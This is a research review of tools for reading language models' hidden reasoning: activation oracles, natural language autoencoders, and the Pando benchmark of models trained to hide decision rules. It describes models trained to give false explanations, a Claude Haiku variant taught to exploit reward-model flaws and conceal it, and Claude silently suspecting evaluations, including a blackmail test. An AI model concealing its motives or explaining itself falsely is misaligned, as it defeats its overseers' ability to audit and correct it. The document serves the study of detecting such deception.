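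These labels record what looks unfaithful to an expert. Reasoning that skips steps may be accurate about the steps it includes, and a complete, fluent argument may be invented. If a model was trained to give convincing false explanations, as some in *Pando* were, an expert could easily mistake them for faithful ones.

The benchmark then scores 11 ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning against the experts' labels. Language models acting as judges usually did best. On Llama 3.1's answers to logic questions, one judge had an F1 score of 77.7 out of 100, while no method that altered the reasoning or the answer options scored above 52.6. The judge may have an advantage because it reads the same text as the experts and looks for similar signs. A method that altered the reasoning and correctly found that the model had ignored it would be marked wrong if the text looked sound to the experts. Shen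 and colleagues plan to investigate whether their signs match how the models actually decide.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) labels reasoning without having anyone judge the text. In one version, the model either solves a problem normally or receives the correct answer and an instruction to write convincing reasoning that leads to it. Reasoning written under that instruction is labeled unfaithful. But a model given the answer can still solve the problem as it writes, so the label describes the instruction more accurately than it describes the computation.

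Another version collects cases in which a model was wrong at first, switched to the right answer after a hint, and did not mention the hint. The hint presumably caused the switch in most of these cases, but perhaps by leading the model to a sound argument it had missed the first time.

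## Reading unspoken calculation from activations

A model that answers without writing out its reasoning leaves no text to check, but its activations may still show how it reached its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Unknown to Claude, the tool was rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate tracing method supported this.

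Another language model wrote those descriptions. It can report what the activations contain, but it can also guess, or do the sum itself.

### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about a target model's activations. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target. Researchers take activations from the target, add them to the oracle's activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, and ask a question such as "What is the secret word?"

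Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. In some, the target model has been told to behave in a certain way, for example like a pirate, and the oracle must describe that behaviour. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive. The oracle also learns to predict the words just before or after the point in a text where an activation came from. None of these tasks teaches it to report a calculation, so explaining how a model did a sum is well outside its training.

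Oracles can generalise far beyond their training data. In one test, the target model had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever stating it, and the oracle had to name the word. Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks, although they had trained only on activations from the original models, which had not yet learned a secret.

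Anthropic also warns that oracles may be too capable. If a model's activations contain several clues that a user is Irish, but the model has not drawn that conclusion, an oracle could draw it and report it as the model's belief. Similarly, if the activations contain 17, 25 and a plus sign, an oracle can answer 42 whether or not the model has added the numbers.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

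*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier tools of this kind, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT, a forerunner of the activation oracle, was trained on a single dataset. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training.

Earlier work tested both tools on ordinary facts, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer, LIT averaged 64 per cent across six kinds of fact and Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. The same model also averaged 64 per cent when given the text and the question without activations. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a tool has read anything from the target's activations.

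Li and colleagues then trained the target on invented people the describer knew nothing about. LIT gave the right country for 72 per cent of them when their attributes fitted their names, and for 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the attributes. When both the names and the attributes were made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on everything.

These failures do not prove that the describer missed information it could have read. The target had learned the facts, but the activations may have represented them only weakly. In a related experiment, even a linear probe recovered only 18 to 38 per cent of the attributes.

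Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, whose result is harder to explain away. They trained the describer on invented facts that the target had never seen. A faithful describer would have had nothing to report and should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. But the higher scores are hard to reach by luck alone, and the obvious explanation is that the describer was answering from its own memory.

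#### Hallucination in oracles

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked on two common complaints about oracles, that they invent details and that their answers are too vague to be wrong. They also tried to make tests harder to pass by text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and uses that text to answer.

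One of their tests takes activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. In another, the oracle has to explain why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 on this second test when it received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. A model that read the full text scored below 2.10, so the activations seem to have added useful information on this task.

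Better training questions, activations from more layers and a stronger injected signal all helped. After an initial dip, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. The dip came when new training questions made the oracle's answers more specific, which exposed more errors.

Asking the oracle repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Among cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but these made up only 19.4 per cent of all cases. Agreement is less reassuring for a calculation, because an oracle that can solve the problem itself may give the same answer every time.

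### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's question can give away the answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle has an obvious guess. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid this by asking no question. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Both train to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The usual score is

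fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If the reconstruction error is 0.3 and guessing the average gives an error of 1, the score is 0.7. The Claude autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers cannot check a description directly. Instead, they measure how well the activation can be reconstructed from the description. But a false description can also allow an accurate reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a text mentions a certain Korean king whenever the text is about Korean history. The reconstructor can learn to treat the king as a sign of Korean history and rebuild the activation accurately, even if the text never mentions him.

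The two models might also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The test provides little evidence about errors like the Korean king, because translation preserves false claims.

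Deleting individual claims was more informative. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the text also helped reconstruction. The pattern was too noisy to show which claims in a given description were true.

Another check is to edit a description, rebuild the activation from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's activations. In one test, Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit involved no specific number, so it cannot have worked by promoting the word Claude then wrote. This result supports the part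 of the description about the reward, although Claude's behaviour here was sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

#### Training on false descriptions

Before the main training, both halves of the autoencoder learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about at some point in a text. In a later 2026 experiment, researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B from ordinary summaries and another from summaries they had told Claude to make false. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked each claim in the autoencoders' descriptions against the text, giving partial credit for partly correct claims.

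| Starting summaries | Variance explained, before main training | Variance explained, after | Average truth of claims, before | Average truth of claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, but almost none of its statements were true. The ordinary autoencoder's statements became less accurate as its reconstruction improved.

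The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may partly explain the result. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that word, reached 0.67. Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

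Qwen 2.5 7B is small and old, and the researchers used a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often. About 64 per cent of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent about named people or things and 24 per cent about other details. But it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either Qwen autoencoder. For a calculation, the low accuracy on details matters most, because the intermediate numbers are details.

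### Anthropic's tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context made it clear. Scores improved during training for three Claude models, sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests are therefore useful for comparing autoencoders, but they don't show that the descriptions contain anything a reader couldn't get from the input. The answer key is also partly an assumption, since the chosen activation may not contain the user's occupation.

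The researchers also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They had no answer key for this, so they checked whether the results changed in the expected direction. The descriptions suggested this suspicion in 4 per cent of 50 coding sessions from ordinary use, and in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

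On an evaluation involving blackmail, Claude sometimes wrote down its suspicion, and the descriptions revealed suspicion in fewer transcripts than the text did. The researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long response, but even descriptions of positions next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

#### Auditing a model with a planted motive

The paper's most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which earlier researchers had planted a motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The supposed study listed 52 flaws in these systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal this.

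An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented flaws. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

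The autoencoder gave agents no advantage when they could search the documents from the first stage of training, because they quickly found the invented study there. It also did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. This was reasonable, but it favored tools that provide such evidence.

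Li and colleagues' objection applies here too. The autoencoder's training texts did not include the invented study, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so the verbalizer had already learned about the study. An auditor may not mind, since the description reveals what the model learned either way, but it is weaker evidence that a particular activation contained the idea. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer named specific flaws without mentioning reward models, which suggests that the descriptions depended on the activations and not just on memory.

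### Mathematics in a single pass

In another 2026 test, researchers examined whether these tools can reveal how a model solves a mathematics problem when it has to answer immediately. The test included about 600 problems from American middle-school competitions and 300 from Hungarian high-school competitions. The researchers used publicly available autoencoders to describe the activation at the last position before each answer in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

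One problem asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma correctly answered 2. The description mentioned the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2, all of which belong to the correct calculation. Most descriptions were much less clear.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the researchers took the median grade. The grading criteria included whether the description gave the model's answer, a method, intermediate values and a coherent route to the answer. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45. Qwen's descriptions were far worse.

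| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Llama, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among others | 84% | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out | 42% | 44% | 0% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps leading to it | 76% | 60% | 14% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 16% | 1% | 0% |

The researchers concluded that the tools may be able to reveal a model's reasoning, but definitely not reliably. The tools did worst on wrong answers, where an explanation would be most useful. Across all problems, only 2 of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had a description that identified a likely mistake with reasonable confidence.

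#### Whether anyone knew the steps

The researchers knew each problem, its correct answer and the model's output, but not how the model had reached that output. The grades for method and coherence therefore measure only how plausible the description is. For a question about the diagonals of an octagon, the description gave the right formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the right answer, 20. Gemma may have used the formula, or it may have remembered the answer and recalled the formula alongside it.

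Low scores are also ambiguous. The autoencoders read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A probe could predict the first token of Gemma's answer about 80 per cent of the time from the last layer, but at the autoencoders' layer it did no better than always guessing "1". If Gemma had not yet selected an answer by that layer, a faithful description would not identify a single answer.

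Several controls suggest that the descriptions could be guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten imitations as from the real description, though it usually did worse with a single imitation.

The researchers also varied the price in a problem about cans of soup, which changed how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three models, the average activation across the versions was closer to the true activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was, so the autoencoders' errors were larger than the differences caused by changing the price. Gemma's descriptions still reflected some of those differences.

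An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B produced output that was more fluent but also more suspect. When given activations from the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer, seemingly just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases, the oracle was almost certainly solving the problem itself.

Even a successful correction can mislead. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, since 65 and 63 are composite, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and applied the difference to Gemma's activations, Gemma answered 6. But across 65 promising cases, such edits corrected 11 answers, and edits taken from another problem at random corrected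 10. Merely disturbing the activations may be enough to change a wrong answer.

### Calculations with better-known steps

Problems with a fixed chain of steps make a better answer key. Brauer and colleagues' work on filler, discussed earlier for recalled facts, also included short systems of equations. One example sets ab to 51 and da to 2ab − 21, then asks for 3da − 79. The expected steps give 102, 81, 243 and 164. The names and numbers are arbitrary, so the model has nothing to recall and a describer has little context to guess from.

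Adding filler before the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31 to 61 per cent. When the model was right, the middle value (81 in the example) was 82.1 per cent of the time among the top two numbers that Brauer and colleagues decoded from the filler positions. Giving the decoded list to a language model raised this only to 82.6 per cent. On sums of two remembered facts, the language model relied heavily on the entries that weren't numbers. It found both numbers 82.3 per cent of the time from the full list, but 36.4 per cent of the time from the numbers alone.

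A model could still avoid the expected steps by simplifying the expression. The example simplifies to 6ab − 142, which leads from 51 to 306 and then to 164 without producing 81. The decoded values are evidence against this route, and replacing activations gives some causal evidence too. The researchers replaced the filler activations with those from another problem that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. That problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, although the model gave it in only 6.4 per cent of cases. As with the earlier transplants, the activations may also have contained the finished answer.

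For sums of two facts, they replaced activations with those from another problem. Replacing the 12 positions where the first number was readable raised the other problem's answer by 65 places in the ranking, compared with 70 for the whole filler region and only 12 for the remaining 41 positions. This links the readable number to the answer much more closely than decoding alone could.

#### Models trained to reason without words

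Latent-reasoning models are designed to skip written steps. They feed their final-layer activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two training methods, Coconut and CODI, each applied to GPT-2 small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

The researchers first checked whether the models needed the unspoken steps. On two logic datasets, the models nearly always gave the same answer when all of the steps were removed. Earlier work had suggested that the models used these steps to search several paths at once, but on these datasets the steps may have contained no necessary reasoning to decode. On arithmetic word problems, the models did need at least some of the steps.

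One arithmetic problem involves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each unspoken step and checked whether these numbers appeared among the top ten tokens in a workable order.

For Coconut with GPT-2, they found the original reference steps in 54 per cent of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65 per cent, and taking the starting numbers from the question raised it to 93 per cent. The other three models, which mostly stored intermediate results, reached 65 to 71 per cent under the most generous rule, but only 8 to 17 per cent if the starting numbers also had to appear in the activations.

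Steps from unrelated problems appeared only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, even when the researchers took the best of five attempts. This shows that the top ten tokens do not match arbitrary steps. However, unrelated steps usually lead to a different answer, so they are easy to rule out. Incorrect steps that lead to the right answer would be a harder comparison.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the steps without a reference solution. They proposed a calculation for each decoded number, changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded number changed as that calculation implied. If the crossword problem had five crosswords instead of three, the 30 should become 50. For Coconut with GPT-2, every step passed at least one of three such checks in 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, and all three in 67 per cent. The rates were much lower for wrong answers.

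These checks show that the decoded numbers change with the question as the proposed calculation predicts. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, they do not show that the model uses those numbers to reach its answer, because the researchers changed only the question, not the activations. Both training methods also used worked solutions, so models that develop unspoken reasoning without such examples may be harder to read.

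## Pando: hidden decision rules trained into 720 language models

An activation oracle can get credit for a calculation that it did itself. A white-box tool can also get credit for information that questioning the model would have revealed. For example, an auditor might use a sparse autoencoder to discover that a model always recommends used cars. If the auditor would have learned this by asking the model, the autoencoder may not have contributed to the auditor's success.

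Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. It matters in practice because the best black-box tools in *AuditBench* (2026) found hidden behaviours more often than the white-box tools did. Pando controls for the confounder by fixing what each model says when asked for its reasons and giving every method the same ten examples of the model's decisions.

### The most a white-box tool can add

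Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let D be the examples of the model's decisions, V any explanation it has given, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on that input. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has X and the information in brackets:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y once D, V and X are known. If W adds no further information about Y, both I and the gain are zero. The gain cannot be negative, because an ideal predictor could ignore W.

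Suppose the examples and the explanation leave a 0.6 chance that the model will answer yes. The best guess is yes, and its accuracy is 0.6. The tool's output then moves the chance to 0.9 in half of such cases and to 0.3 in the other half. Guessing yes in the first half is right 90 per cent of the time and guessing no in the second is right 70 per cent of the time, so accuracy rises to 0.8. This gain of 0.2 is smaller than the average change in the probability, which is 0.3. The proof shows that the gain can never exceed the average change, then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to derive an upper limit on the average change from the mutual information. In this example that limit is 0.32.

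The limit applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor may miss a pattern in the examples, and a tool that points out the pattern will raise the predictor's score. A gain over a real baseline therefore does not prove that the tool found information the examples lacked.

### A hidden rule for buying cars

In one of Pando's three scenarios, a model reads a description of a car and answers whether to buy it. Each description has ten fields. Five have two possible values each (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition), and five are numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon, number of seats and price).

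The hidden rule is a decision tree, a series of tests that leads to a yes or a no. Each tree has a depth d between 1 and 4. It uses d of the ten fields, and every path through it tests all d. For example, a tree of depth 2 might give a yes to used cars that do more than 35 miles per gallon and to new cars that do 35 or less. The researchers chose the answers at random, keeping the share of yeses between 40 and 60 per cent, so the rules make little commercial sense and an auditor cannot guess them from general knowledge about cars.

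Zhong and colleagues trained each rule into a separate copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 100,000 examples. They didn't put the rule in the prompt because a tool might then have succeeded just by reading the prompt back. The training examples used about 1,000 sentence patterns, and the test used a different one. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95 per cent of 2,000 new inputs.

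Pando has three training conditions. The table shows what a model with the example rule might learn to write about a used car that gets 42 miles per gallon.

| Condition | Model's output |
|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | yes, because condition = Used and mpg > 35 |
| No explanation | yes |
| False explanation | yes, because color = White and price < 50,000 |

The answer follows the true decision tree, but the false explanation comes from a second tree that shares no fields with it. The stated reasons may therefore contradict each other from one car to the next, which could make a careful auditor suspicious.

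The researchers trained 20 models for each combination of depth, condition and scenario, or 720 in total. The other two scenarios involve choosing a film and deciding whether a request violates a safety policy.

Many of the rules are simpler than their depth suggests. If the example rule also gave a yes to new cars that do more than 35 miles per gallon, and a no to other new cars, condition would make no difference. Suppose a tree of depth 2 divides the cars into four equal groups, using the same threshold on both branches. Exactly two groups must get a yes to keep the share of yes answers between 40 and 60 per cent. In four of the six ways to choose those two groups, a single field determines the answer. *How to train your model organism* reports that for 10 of the 20 depth-2 car rules checked, one field was enough to reproduce the rule's answers on the test inputs. The same was true of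 2 of the 20 depth-3 rules.

### Ten examples and one tool

For each model, Zhong and colleagues drew 100 inputs on which the model had followed its rule. The answer is yes for half of them, so guessing would score 50 per cent. An agent sees the model's answers to ten of these inputs and, in most cases, one tool's output on the same ten. GPT-5.1 uses this material to write a rule in plain English, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the other 90 inputs. Every agent gets the same ten examples and instructions, so only the extra information differs.

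The main baseline is an agent that sees only the examples. Another black-box agent also gets the model's stated reasons. To get these reasons, the researchers start the model's response with its answer and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens, which is seldom enough to state a rule with four fields.

Two baselines use no language model. One gives each new car the same answer as the most similar example. The other draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. The tree search has an advantage over the other agents because its designers built in the form of the rule.

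The white-box tools include the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing, a method that lists the tokens whose embeddings most resemble the activations, and two gradient methods, relevance patching and plain Gradient L2. Gradient L2 is the method that did best on BERT's planted cues. Pando applies it to the difference between the model's scores for yes and no, then adds up the results for each field.

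### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching as a quick substitute for activation patching. It resembles attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate behind EAP. Gradients can be unreliable in deep networks, so relevance patching replaces them with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method starts from the output and divides it layer by layer among the parts that produced it, using rules meant to keep the total the same.

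Suppose part of a network multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6. If we multiply each value by its gradient, the first gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6 and the second gets 2 × 3 = 6. The total is 12, twice the output. Relevance propagation halves both credits, so they add up to 6. Other rules treat attention weights and activation-rescaling factors as constants.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with real activation patching in eight models, including Gemma-2-2B, on the task of choosing between two names. Relevance patching was generally the more accurate approximation. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with the real effects was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Relevance patching also requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each type of network.

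In Pando, Zhong and colleagues apply the modified rules while working backwards from the answer to the input, then add up the magnitudes of the scores for each field's tokens. Despite its name, this version does not replace any activations, so it is a feature attribution method like the plain gradient.

One model's hidden rule was to buy any used car. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave condition the highest score, 7.85, but price scored nearly as high at 6.82. Colour scored lowest at 0.91. The other tools gave GPT-5.1 much less useful information. The logit lens mostly listed punctuation and forms of "yes", and the top sparse autoencoder feature in the first layer had the description "code structure and related programming concepts".

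### What the methods scored

The table gives average scores, in percent, over the three scenarios. Accuracy covers the 90 unseen decisions, and field F1 compares the fields in the agent's rule with those that affect the answer.

| Method | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, faithful | Accuracy, false | Field F1, no explanation | Field F1, faithful | Field F1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
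| Examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Asking the model | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
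| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Tree search | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| Most similar example | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – | – | – |

The three conditions worked as intended. Asking the models to explain their decisions was the best method when the explanations were faithful, but worse than using the examples alone when the explanations were false. Asking also helped slightly when the models had learned to give no explanation, because some still named a relevant field when pushed to continue after "because".

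Relevance patching was the most accurate method when the models gave no explanation or a false one, beating the examples-only baseline by 4.7 and 3.7 percentage points, respectively. The plain gradient beat the baseline by 2.9 and 2.6 points. No other white-box tool beat the baseline by more than about half a point in any condition, and circuit tracing was up to 2.3 points worse.

The tree search makes the gains in accuracy look less impressive. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it scored 78.5 per cent in the false-explanation condition, almost the same as relevance patching and slightly better than the plain gradient. GPT-5.1 had evidently not made full use of the ten examples, so some of a tool's gain may come from helping GPT-5.1 use them better. The 90 per cent confidence intervals also extend about two points either side of each accuracy score.

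Field F1 scores are stronger evidence for the gradient methods. With no explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4, compared with 68.0 for the tree search and 61.6 for the examples alone. The comparison with the tree search is inexact because the researchers had to infer the tree search's fields from how often the surviving trees used them.

#### Deeper rules and fewer examples

As the rules got deeper, relevance patching's lead over the examples-only agent shrank in prediction accuracy but grew in field F1. At depth 2, relevance patching predicted 90.4 per cent of decisions correctly and the agent 83.9 per cent. At depth 4, the scores were 60.8 and 57.2 per cent. Relevance patching's lead in field F1 rose from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 at depth 4.

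A tree of depth 4 has 16 paths, so ten examples leave at least six paths uncovered. If the paths were equally common, someone who knew every test in the tree but not the answers at the ends of the paths could learn the answer for about 48 per cent of new cases from ten random examples. Guessing the rest would bring accuracy to about 74 per cent. Low accuracy at this depth is therefore partly due to the lack of examples. The rules from relevance patching also included only 46 per cent of the relevant fields on average, although 81 per cent of the fields they included were correct.

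Information from inside the model helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples, relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the baseline in both the no-explanation and false-explanation conditions. The gap narrowed with more examples, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

The results behind these averages varied a lot between runs. *How to train your model organism* ran the relevance patching agent five times on one depth-3 model. The agent gave a different kind of rule almost every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 per cent. On a depth-1 model, it found the correct rule in all five runs. An auditor who ran the tool only once on a complicated model could easily get the wrong rule.

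#### Whether false explanations mislead the tools

Zhong and colleagues also checked how often agents wrongly included fields from the false explanations. When agents asked the model, they included these decoys 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 15.2 per cent expected if their mistakes were spread evenly over the irrelevant fields. With relevance patching, they included them 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 5.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

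The agents with white-box tools never saw the false explanations, so the text could not have misled them. But the models had learned to name the decoy fields right after answering, which could have made those fields look important internally. The results suggest that this training had little effect on the tools.

### Fields a model represents and fields it uses

To investigate why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues converted the tools' output into a score for each of the five two-valued fields in the 80 car models trained without explanations. For the gradient methods, they added up the scores of the field's tokens. For the logit lens, they used the score it gave the field's name as a possible next word. For sparse autoencoders, they added up the activations of features whose descriptions mentioned the field.

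Pando then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from sources such as the field's identity and its relevance to the decision. Suppose a tool gives condition a score of 10 and colour a score of 2, whatever the rule. Field identity explains all the variation, and the scores are useless for finding the rule. If a tool instead gives 10 to any field the rule uses and 2 to any other, relevance to the decision explains all the variation.

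In the table, each column gives the additional variation explained after accounting for the columns to its left. The sparse autoencoder rows differ in how the researchers selected features.

| Method | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
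| Sparse autoencoder, strongest features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, rarer features favoured | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The researchers conclude that gradient methods detect which fields decide the output, while most other methods detect how the model represents the task. A model that reads about a BMW will probably represent the brand whether or not the rule uses it. When the sparse autoencoder favoured rarer features, the descriptions of those features mentioned condition about 110 times on average if the rule ignored it and 123 times if the rule used it. They never mentioned colour, even when the rule used it.

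A separate analysis of all ten fields tested whether a field's score distinguished models that used the field from models that did not. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for relevance patching and 0.85 for the plain gradient. It was about 0.50, no better than chance, for the logit lens and every version of the sparse autoencoder. For colour, the logit lens scored 0.22, so the word "color" tended to be a more likely output when the rule didn't use colour.

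The low scores may partly reflect how the researchers converted the output. A model can rely on fuel economy to answer yes or no without treating "mpg" as a likely next word. A feature that tracked the decisive field would also receive no credit if its description did not mention the field. But the conversion cannot fully explain the low scores, because GPT-5.1 was given the tools' fuller output in the main test and still did no better than with the examples alone.

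The good result for gradients is less surprising, because a gradient measures how the output responds to changes in the input. The larger share for relevance patching suggests that its modified rules remove much of the noise from the plain gradient.

### An automated search for better tools

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve on these methods. It tested 78 versions of an interpretability agent in about 25.5 hours, for about $600. The first version combined the plain gradient with asking the model. Claude Code could use only the car models trained without explanations to guide its changes.

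| Models | Relevance patching, accuracy | Final agent, accuracy | Relevance patching, field F1 | Final agent, field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanation | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| Other scenarios, no explanation | 79.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| All scenarios, false explanation | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

Claude switched to relevance patching within five minutes. After that, it mostly improved how GPT-5.1 received and used the information. For example, it took the fields with the highest scores, searched for thresholds that fitted the ten examples and suggested these one-field rules to GPT-5.1. This resembles the tree search, so some of the gain again came from making better use of the examples. More than 45 other attempts failed, including ones based on sparse autoencoders, attention weights and probes.

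One of the final agent's mistakes shows that an agent can fail to use information the tool has found. The rule used drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and these three fields had the highest attribution scores. But Claude had told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed. GPT-5.1 left out horsepower, settled on buying white cars with front-wheel drive, and predicted 75 per cent of the unseen decisions correctly.

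The researchers take the small gains as a sign that further progress may require substantially new methods. This is reasonable but tentative, since it rests on one search by one agent. Early scores in the search were also noisy. The same code scored 83.5 per cent in one run and 77.3 per cent in another on a quick test with four models, and Claude then switched to a test with 40.

### How far the results apply

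Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models use decision trees internally, since a model could follow its rule almost perfectly by some other method. This does not undermine the scores, which concern only the model's answers and the fields that affect them. But it makes Pando an incomplete test of circuit tracing, because a trace could describe the real mechanism correctly without helping GPT-5.1 state a rule. The researchers also had to filter the traces and cut them to about 200,000 tokens so GPT-5.1 could read them.

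The task suits gradient methods unusually well. Each field corresponds to a few particular words in the prompt, so adding up the scores for those words ranks the fields the agent has to choose between. A real model's hidden motive might depend on something that no particular word expresses, such as whether the user seems gullible, and a ranking of words would then be much harder to interpret.

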